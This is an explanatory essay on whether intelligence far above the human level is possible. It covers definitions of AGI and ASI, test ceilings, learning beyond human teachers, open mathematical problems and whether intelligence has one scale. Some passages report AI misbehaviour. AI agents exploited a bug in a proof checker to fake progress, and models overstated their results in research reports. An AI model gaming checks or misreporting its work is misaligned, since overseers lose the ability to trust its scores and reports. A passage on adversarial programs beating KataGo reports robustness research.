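# Intelligence Above the Human Level: Whether It Is Possible and How to Reason About Minds We Cannot Fully Understand

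## What do "human-level" and "superintelligent" mean?

Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level in nearly all kinds of mental work, from science and engineering to planning and persuasion. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over whether it could exist. AI systems now match people at many writing, programming and mathematics tasks. Some observers reason that because AI is approaching human cognition, human cognition is probably close to the most that any mind can achieve.

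The inference treats three questions as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is whether intelligence much higher than the human kind is possible at all. The second is whether present methods, chiefly the training of very large neural networks on data, will produce it. The third is whether people would recognise it. A training method might stall at the human level even though far better minds are possible, and a system might pass that level without anyone being able to tell by how much. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted. They leave open whether today's methods can reach even the human level, and they describe measuring general intelligence above that level with any finite test as an unsolved problem.

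### AGI and ASI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for human-level AI, a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. A system is "superhuman" at a particular task if it outperforms the best humans at it, regardless of how well it does at other tasks. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, but it can do almost nothing else. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

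Definitions of superintelligence differ on which humans it must outperform. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* refers to exceeding the performance of "humans" in "virtually all domains of interest", a phrase that *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review of the book, takes as its starting point. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, an effort on the scale of a whole research field or a large corporation. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) reliably outperforms this hypothetical group and finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time.

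The experts in this comparison have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard defined relative to humans would otherwise rise with technology. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task, which experts with ten years and 2010 computers could not do. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as ASI once help from a large group of people no longer improves its results. They set it aside, partly because it could lead readers to conclude wrongly that people would then have no role. Someone must still direct such a system towards results that people find worthwhile.

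These definitions leave a wide gap between AGI, which Genewein and colleagues place at the level of the median person, and ASI. A system that matched experts in every field but surpassed them in none would fall in that gap, and Genewein and colleagues allow that one could also call it a form of superintelligence.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, sets out an earlier scale with intermediate levels. It grades AI systems by performance and by breadth, which is either narrow or general.

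| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
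| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

A general system qualifies for a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, however well it does on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT competent at short essays and simple coding but no more than emerging at most other tasks, so they rated it Emerging AGI overall.

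The two DeepMind papers share authors but do not quite agree. At the top, Morris and colleagues' level 5 requires a system to beat every individual, while Genewein and colleagues require it to beat large groups. Lower down, Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI, which matches the median human, with level 2. But Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's written English with that of people fluent in English. The difference is slight for writing a letter but large for writing software, since the median adult cannot program. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is "exceptional" in one paper and superhuman in the other. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that Morris and colleagues' scale treats breadth as all or nothing. They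 would grade breadth in five steps, by how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

### Which humans?

Most of these disagreements arise because the phrase "human-level" doesn't specify the standard of comparison. The standard could be the median adult, the median professional or the best person alive. It could also be an organisation. Companies routinely design and build airliners, which no single person could do. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations strong examples of collective intelligence. If the standard is a single person, then something above the human level at some tasks has existed for centuries.

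Tools raise a similar difficulty. An accountant can do more with a spreadsheet than with a pencil, so the human standard depends on which tools the person has. Morris and colleagues suggest that the right comparison depends on the use. For example, to decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, one should compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that driver is the realistic alternative.

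Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, considers "human-level" fatally vague and calls it no more than "a sociological comparison". People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to average them. Majumdar also argues that humans are not general in any formal sense. They fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and they find everyday conversation easy only because their surroundings have prepared them for it. On this view, any claim of generality is undefined until someone states the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources are allowed. That seems right, but we can solve the problem by stating these things when we compare a system with humans.

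Whether an AI system counts as "human-level" or "superintelligent" depends heavily on how those terms are defined. Suppose, for example, that an AI system and three kinds of people take the same four tests, each scored out of 100.

| Test | AI system | Median adult | Median professional | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | 100 | 30 | 60 | 94 |
| Translating a contract | 85 | 10 | 80 | 98 |
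| Planning a team's week | 55 | 55 | 70 | 95 |
| Following the plot of a film | 20 | 85 | 90 | 97 |
| Average | 65 | 45 | 75 | 96 |

The system is superhuman at multiplication, matches the median adult at planning and is very bad at films. Its average score is above the median adult's but below the median professional's. If only these four tests mattered, Genewein and colleagues would count it as AGI, because it equals or beats the median adult on three of them. It would not reach level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale, because it beats the median professional on only two. The system is therefore above, at or below human level, depending on how the term is defined.

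Researchers call such a profile jagged, and some real models have one. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring jaggedness by how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average on each task. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 1.99 standard deviations above average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both. The two averages come from different groups of people. The mathematics group had entered a demanding contest, so the same distance above its average means more than it would among the general public. Morris and colleagues compare models with groups because individual people have uneven abilities too. They add that a human-level system need not be human-like, because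 it can match people on average with a different pattern of strengths.

Jaggedness makes progress toward AGI hard to measure. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, a system that exceeds humans in 80 per cent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 per cent contain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) drops the term AGI because it has no clear finish line, but keeps "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. The higher bar is arguably clearer, because when the gap is vast it matters little whether the system is compared with a typical adult or a leading expert.

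### Speed, numbers and quality

A mind could also be superior in more than one way. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises the three ways he distinguishes.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A scholar whose mind ran a thousand times faster than normal would finish a year's work in less than nine hours, and a colleague's ten-second reply would feel to her like a wait of nearly three hours.

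A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present group. It does best at work that can be divided into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. Companies and academic fields are the closest existing equivalents, although Bostrom reserves the term for much more powerful systems. A million copies of one AI engineer, all working on parts of a single design, would be a better example. According to the guide, present-day collectives move slowly compared with the people in them.

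A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, without needing greater speed or numbers. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals. As far as anyone knows, chimpanzees would not develop algebra even if they had more time or there were more of them.

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can take on immediately, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. Genewein and colleagues' test measures only results, so a system could pass it in any of the three forms. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of labour. To match that in one year, a machine of expert ability would have to think 100,000 times as fast as a person, or 100,000 copies of it would have to work in parallel at human speed. Equal labour does not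 guarantee an equal result, because some problems can't be divided into parallel tasks and others may need an idea that none of the copies would have.

This distinction matters for the inference that human intelligence is near the top. Someone who believes that human thinking is already about as good in quality as thinking can be may still accept that it might go much faster, or that far more of it might happen at once.

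### Vallor's objection

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues that the word "superhuman" reduces human intelligence to the performance of tasks. At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI, how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being more than human. Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, and Vallor replies that this treats a human being as nothing more than a versatile machine for completing tasks. She fears that people who accept this view of themselves will come to value their own agency less.

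Vallor also said in an interview with Nautilus that AGI once meant a machine that lacked nothing a human mind has. OpenAI then defined it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which she said leaves only "something that your boss can replace you with". But as Morris and colleagues recount in their paper on levels, the term first appeared in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology, and it already covered systems usable in industrial or military operations. The researchers who popularised it a few years later meant a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically do. Vallor's ideal is closer to "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's name for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind.

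A defender of the word "superhuman" can accept most of what Vallor says. Calling AlphaFold superhuman compares its predictions with those of scientists and implies nothing about empathy or human worth. Morris and colleagues define AGI, as a matter of principle, by what a system can do rather than by its internal processes, and they note that scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. A system able to outwit its operators would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious. Vallor does not dispute that powerful AI needs governing, but she objects that the argument for governing it doesn't need the word "superhuman."

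The defender has more trouble with another of Vallor's examples. She told Nautilus that she once tried to explain to a leading figure in AGI that justice has no mathematical solution, because it involves conflicting values that no single scale can measure, so people have to deliberate and negotiate. He answered that she must be bad at maths. If she is right about justice, "better than the best humans" has no settled meaning for work that involves such conflicts. Anyone who claims that a system is superior at virtually all tasks has to exclude that work or score it by a standard that some people reject.

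### AI systems in December 2026

Genewein and colleagues write that AI systems are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. These systems have settled long-open problems in mathematics, moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. They can take in several books in seconds. Whether the best of them count as AGI depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models already qualified because of their breadth alone. There is a strong case that today's systems qualify if the standard is the median adult working on a computer, but it is still unsettled whether they match skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. None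 yet outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything, as an ASI would have to.

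## If AI is nearing human level, does that suggest human level is the top?

The belief that human intelligence is near the top usually rests on a pattern in the history of AI. On many tests, AI scores started near zero, climbed towards the scores of skilled people and then levelled off. In its strongest form, the argument from that pattern runs as follows:

1. On tests of many different kinds, AI scores have climbed to about the level of skilled people.
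2. Near that level, they have flattened.
3. The best explanation for so many scores flattening at the same place is a limit on intelligence itself, not far above the human level.
4. Therefore human intelligence is probably close to the most that any mind can have.

AI's rise toward the human level is not evidence that the human level is the top, because a system on its way to far greater ability would also have to pass through it. Levelling off there would be strong evidence of a limit if human and AI minds had developed independently. Natural selection shaped human brains over millions of years, while engineers make AI models by adjusting billions of numbers until the models perform well. If two such different processes stopped at the same level, a shared upper limit would probably be a better explanation than coincidence.

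But that reasoning fails if one climber was following the other's footprints. Language models learn from what people have written, take tests that people set and receive marks that people award. Any of these could flatten a score near the human level even if far higher intelligence is possible. (Natural selection may also have stopped for reasons of its own. AISafety.info mentions that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.)

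### When the test runs out

A test can't measure ability beyond what its questions require. In a standard model of testing, a test-taker with ability *a* has a 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)) chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty *d*. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The table applies this formula to a test of 100 equally difficult questions and to a second test whose questions are six units harder.

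| Ability minus difficulty of first test | Expected score, first test | Chance of a perfect score, first test | Expected score, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7 | Almost 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 50 | Almost 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 0.8% | 4.7 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 78% | 50 |
| 9 | 99.99 | 99% | 95.3 |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next. On the first test, a six-unit rise from −3 to 3 adds about 90 points, but the same rise from 3 to 9 adds fewer than five. The two most able systems would both score exactly 100 about three times in four, so they would usually tie. On the harder test, they are 45 points apart. Mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling further. If the key is wrong for two questions in 100, a system that knows every answer scores 98.

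A real example is *FrontierMath*, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched the most difficult level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best systems.

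Under the formula, a score of 5 per cent puts a model 2.9 units below the difficulty of the test, and 97.6 per cent puts it 3.7 units above. That is a gain of about 6.6 units in 14 months. A second gain of the same size would raise the score by only 2.4 points. The calculation is rough, since real problems vary in difficulty and Epoch had revised the set, but it shows that we can learn little about a model from the flat part of such a curve.

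Some flattening is real, though. According to Genewein and colleagues, giving today's models more computing time to think about a question soon stops helping, and their performance levels off well before they can answer all the questions. Such plateaus need to be explained by how the models work, and the most obvious explanation is that they learned from people.

### Can a pupil surpass its teachers?

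Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote. One might expect a perfect imitator to be exactly as good as the people it imitates. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this in an idealised setting, where a model learns from several experts and has unlimited data. The model that predicts the experts best gives each answer as often as they do on average. Its expected mark is therefore the average of their marks, which can't exceed the best expert's.

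The theorem no longer applies if the model always gives its most probable answer instead of giving each answer as often as the experts do. Engineers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses answers in the proportions it has learned. Near 0, it almost always chooses the most probable one, which amounts to taking a vote among the experts.

Voting can greatly improve accuracy. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 51.2 per cent of questions and exactly two are right on 38.4 per cent, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five such experts, it is right 94.2 per cent of the time. A model that had learned from these experts and always gave the majority's answer would be right more often than any of them.

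The gain disappears if the experts make the same mistakes. If all three are wrong about the same fifth of the questions, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, no better than any of them alone. On questions so hard that each expert is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time, even if their errors are independent. Voting removes scattered errors but reinforces common ones, and a much better mind would need to correct the errors that nearly everyone makes.

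Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They drew on about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small language models to predict the written record of each game, one character at a time, without a board or the rules. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. At a temperature near 0, the first two models played at a level of about 1500, better than any player in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players in its own.

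The reason seems to be that weak players mostly make reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The 1500-rated group's games were less varied, so there was less scattered error to remove. Zhang and colleagues liken a 1000-rated player to a noisy 1500-rated player, but say the same comparison doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players.

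All three models therefore ended up near 1500. Someone who knew chess only from these models could have used the flattening argument to conclude that chess can't be played much better, yet engines play far better than even human champions. The limit came from the data and the training method. Sceptics can also find some support in the experiment, because Zhang and colleagues say that averaging out errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert couldn't.

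Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two ways besides averaging out errors that a model can surpass its teachers. In "skill selection", the model follows each expert on the subjects that expert knows. In "skill generalization", it combines what different experts know to answer questions that none of them could. They trained models on simulated experts, each with partial knowledge of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of variety in the data help a model surpass them.

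A system can also learn without a teacher. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search then explores how the game might continue and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training makes the network more likely to suggest the better move next time, so the next search starts with better suggestions. The rules determine who has won, so training doesn't need human judgement.

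Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, does something similar for problems whose answers a program can check. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. The developers reward the successful attempt, which makes similar reasoning more likely, and then move on to harder problems. Nobody needs to know the solution beforehand. But if the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, 500 attempts will almost certainly produce nothing to reward.

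This kind of training has grown fast. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as the initial training on human text, or more. They also cite evidence that a model trained naively on its own output stops improving and can get worse. To keep improving, it has to train on output better than it would normally produce, which it can get by using search or a reliable check.

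### Human graders

People can reward only the quality they can recognise. Suppose they compare two legal analyses, one good and one much better. If they can't tell which is which, each wins about half the time, and the better one's score stays flat however much it improves. They may even prefer the worse analysis because it is easier to follow. Developers also use such ratings to train models, and because the ratings don't reward improvements that the graders miss, the graders' limit can become the model's.

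To keep improving, an AI system needs feedback that is both fast and accurate. Above the human level, people may be unable to supply enough of it, and Genewein and colleagues think progress might stall as a result. They call this general difficulty the evaluation problem.

Replacing the graders with programs can make rising scores as misleading as flat ones, because an AI may exploit a bug in the program. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it turn a hard problem into a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, though other agents objected. A score based on that checker would have kept rising without the agents getting better at mathematics.

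### How long AI took to cross the human range

If intelligence had a ceiling near the level of the best humans, AI progress should slow as systems approach that level and stop near it. We can check this against past progress. The research group AI Impacts (2020) compiled histories of how long AI took to go from matching weak human performers to matching strong ones. Its pages *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) cover Go and recognizing objects in photographs.

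| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

In draughts and Go, programs kept improving past the level of the best players. Go programs passed it in 2017 and were still improving in 2020. Image recognition programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and three more to reach the level of a trained one, then kept improving for another five, up to the time of writing. These narrow tasks can't settle whether human level is the top for intelligence in general, but in each of them it was possible to perform above the top of the human range.

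Cases where AI took a long time to cross the range of human ability also show that slow progress can easily be mistaken for a halt. In the 1990s, Go programs were better than beginners and worse than professionals, as they had been for years. Their level alone could not have shown whether they were near the limit of the game or, as it turned out, about two decades from beating every human.

Mathematics has moved much faster. In the middle of 2025, AI models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the world's best school pupils (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). About 16 months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

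### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems make a useful test because the maximum score is above the human level. No human has solved any of them beforehand, so every human starts at zero.

In early December 2026, djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

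An older estimate suggests a similar usual pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and found that about half are resolved within 100 years. At that rate, 100 open conjectures would yield about one resolution every 17 months, or a third of one in six months. The recent rate is about 90 times higher. The comparison is loose, because the lists differ and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

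In October 2026, OpenAI published a model's results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had been given, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model had solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider at least three of the results to be at the level that wins a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The model still failed to produce a publishable result on about nine problems in ten, so it was far below the maximum on this test.

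Only 21 per cent of the 372 results are counterexamples, so AI doesn't seem to do well here only by searching for them, which can reward patience more than insight. Djbinder found that, among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

A better objection is that AI has only supplied more labour. Perhaps any competent mathematician could have solved many of these problems with enough time, but nobody had enough. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text in which a model reads and writes. A person talking for eight hours a day would need roughly 10 to 200 days to say that much. Mathematicians have spent longer than that on famous problems without success, so more labour is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though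 it may be a large part of it.

Forecasts that AI progress would halt have not lasted long. By May 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* had described AI as "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a program can check a formally written proof. The same generation of models does worse on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability.

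### The abstraction barrier

The most serious argument for a plateau is that AI may struggle to form new concepts. A model can prove many theorems with ideas that people already have, but it may be able to do little else. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the abstraction barrier and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner.

People spent thousands of years observing the world, forming concepts such as force and cause, and writing about it. A language model trained on that writing receives the concepts ready-made, as symbols, and becomes extremely good at combining them. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because that requires an agent that experiences the world and can connect physical reality to symbols. If so, the rapid rise in test scores shows that AI has mastered what people already know how to define and check, and gives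 no reason to expect AI to surpass human reasoning at the same speed.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model would arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

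That seems right, but no single human could have done it either. In the more than two centuries between Newton's *Principia* and general relativity, many people did experiments, built instruments and corrected one another. A fair test would give the model the same opportunities, or ask it for a smaller step.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test with a smaller step. According to *'It's Soon'*, a 2026 article in The Free Press Journal, he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The system would have most of what Einstein had to work with, including calculus, electromagnetism and special relativity. Success would count heavily against the abstraction barrier. Failure would be harder to interpret, since far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern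 model. Hassabis expects human-level AI within two or three years, so he isn't offering the test as a reason to think that progress will stop.

Lerchner's claim about experience is the most disputable part of the argument. Someone could accept that new concepts must come from contact with the world and still think that a robot or an automated laboratory could provide that contact, whether or not the machine has experiences. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI might get past the barrier by learning from raw sensor data and acting on its surroundings. They add that progress might still slow to the pace of experiments, because new theories have to be confirmed by experiment, and chemical reactions and biological processes take time. Even if the barrier holds for each system, a large collective of systems might still exceed the human level.

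### A training method that AI failed to match

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention, in which Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a way of training AI. The standard was self-distillation policy optimisation, a recent method from human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The tested models had not seen the paper that introduced this method, so they could not simply recall it.

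They ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their written reports. Two newer models did better but still achieved less than the human method, which they already knew of.

The finding is some evidence against the view that AI will soon take over AI research. The models had a clear goal and could measure their progress towards it, conditions in which reinforcement learning usually works well, but they still missed an idea that people had found. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an analysis of a separate set of trials, likewise attributes the agents' difficulties to a lack of creativity and judgment, though it leaves open how quickly better training might supply them.

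Still, this is one experiment with one demanding target. Researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work, so matching a published success on request is harder than doing a typical researcher's job. Most researchers, given the same budget and an unfamiliar problem, might also fall well short.

### A limit on methods or a limit on intelligence

Successes are stronger evidence than failures in this dispute. A system that outperforms every human at some task proves that a higher level was possible there and that existing methods could reach it. A failure counts against the system that failed and perhaps against the methods behind it, but a different design might still succeed.

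The evidence from mathematics and games therefore bears on both questions, but only for those tasks. It shows that people can be surpassed at finding proofs and playing Go, but not that present methods will get as far in fields where good feedback is scarce, such as running a company or working out a new physics.

The abstraction barrier and the Epoch experiment are serious evidence about present methods. But both involve something that people have done and that AI failed, or is expected to fail, to do. Einstein found general relativity, and human researchers found the training method. If AI is still worse than the best humans at invention, its present level can't show that intelligence goes no higher than theirs.

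To show that there is a true ceiling, we need an argument that no mind could do better. We have one for noughts and crosses, which a careful adult can play perfectly. One can work through every possible game and confirm that neither player can force a win. A plateau in good players' scores would not be enough to show this. Nobody has a comparable argument for science or planning, let alone for intelligence as a whole.

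## Is there one scale of intelligence, and does it have an upper end?

We can call a level of intelligence the highest only if we can rank minds from lower to higher. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that we can't. He compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of species, which put reptiles above fish, mammals above reptiles and people above everything else. He writes that the ladder of species was a myth, because all living species have been evolving for the same three billion years, and he thinks the ladder of intelligence is a myth too. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, since each is good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that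 intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

The objection counts equally against the belief that humans are near the top, because without a scale there is no top. Kelly still asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" The question makes sense if he means the maximum of each dimension, and he does think each has a limit. But his own examples of squirrels and calculators show that people are well below the maximum in some dimensions.

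### Better at everything

We can compare two minds without a common scale if one *dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. This only requires ranking them within each task, without deciding how to weigh arithmetic against music. In the earlier example of four tests, the best person outscores the median professional on all four and so dominates them. The AI system in that example is superhuman at multiplication but doesn't dominate even the median adult, who follows films far better.

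Dominance leaves most pairs of minds unranked. If every comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance that one of two minds dominates the other would be one in two for two tasks, one in 512 for ten tasks and about one in half a million for 20. Real abilities tend to be correlated, which makes dominance more likely, but a single weakness is enough to prevent it. Definitions of superintelligence avoid this problem by requiring superiority at "virtually all" tasks. Dominance also doesn't measure how far apart two minds are. A program dominates its predecessor even if the only difference is that it wins one more chess game in a thousand.

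Kelly predicts that no single machine will ever do everything better than people do. He reasons that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind must lose to specialists. But a machine could be better than humans at everything without being better than every specialised machine, and it can use specialised machines as parts. A system that passes arithmetic to a calculator and chess to a chess engine does each about as well as those tools do, provided it can tell which one to use. Trade-offs are also hardest to avoid when resources are fixed, as they are for a brain that has to fit inside a skull. A larger computer can be better in several respects at once.

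If we count every conceivable task, though, Kelly is right. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no agent dominates any other across all the tasks a computer could simulate. If two agents would act differently at some point, we can always invent a task that brings both to that point, then rewards the first forever and the second never. We can also invent a task that does the reverse, so each agent beats the other at something. The proof applies equally to a chess champion and a program that does nothing, so it can't show that "smarter" is meaningless in ordinary use. But it does mean that dominance is useful only once we specify which tasks count.

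### Go players who beat each other in a circle

Even within a single game such as Go, players can't always be ranked in a strict order. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo had enough thinking time to be superhuman. Its odd style of play led KataGo into serious blunders, but it didn't work against people, and most amateurs could beat the new program.

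The results form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the strange program, and the strange program beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues note that some researchers had expected such circles to disappear among very strong players.

KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of the kind that had defeated it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. The retrained programs could withstand the original opponent, but newly trained opponents beat all three kinds of defended program. In one case, retraining the attacker raised its win rate from zero to 92 per cent, using a small fraction of the computing that had gone into the defence. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the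 weakness comes from learning by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does.

So a player can be far above the human level on average and still have a weakness that a beginner would not have. Ranking Go players is still useful for most purposes, since almost all of them fall into order and the exception is a program that researchers built to break that order. Go also has an upper end, even though the players below it don't form a single line. In any finite game without chance or hidden information, some way of playing guarantees the best result that the rules allow, whatever the opponent does, so no opponent could exploit a perfect player.

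### IQ and Elo

Much of the confusion about levels of intelligence far above the human one comes from using IQ as the unit. An IQ is a rank within a population. Test designers set the average at 100 and spread the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. A score of 130 puts a person in the top 2.3 per cent, 145 is about one person in 740, and 160 is one in 32,000. A score of 195 is one in eight billion, roughly the number of people alive. An IQ of 250 would be one person in 10²³, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so "an AI with an IQ of 250" doesn't describe any level of intelligence.

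Even within the normal range, IQ ranks people but doesn't measure how far apart they are in ability. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 145 to 160 are both 15 points, but that doesn't mean they are equal gains in ability.

An Elo rating, the usual measure of skill in chess and Go, comes from the results of contests. Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it is the logarithm of a simpler quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player ten times as strong as another wins at odds of 10 to 1. Each tenfold increase in strength adds 400 Elo points, so a gap of 800 points means odds of 100 to 1.

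No set of ratings can describe the circle of wins in Go. The odd program wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, which would put its rating about 600 points above KataGo's. KataGo is rated above professionals, and professionals above amateurs, so the odd program should easily beat amateurs, but it loses to them.

Progress looks different depending on whether we measure strength or its logarithm. The table, which ignores draws, shows this for an imaginary chess program that gains 400 Elo points every ten years.

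| Year | Elo points above champion | Strength relative to champion | Wins per 100 games against champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | −400 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 30 | 400 | 10 | 91 |
| 40 | 800 | 100 | 99 |

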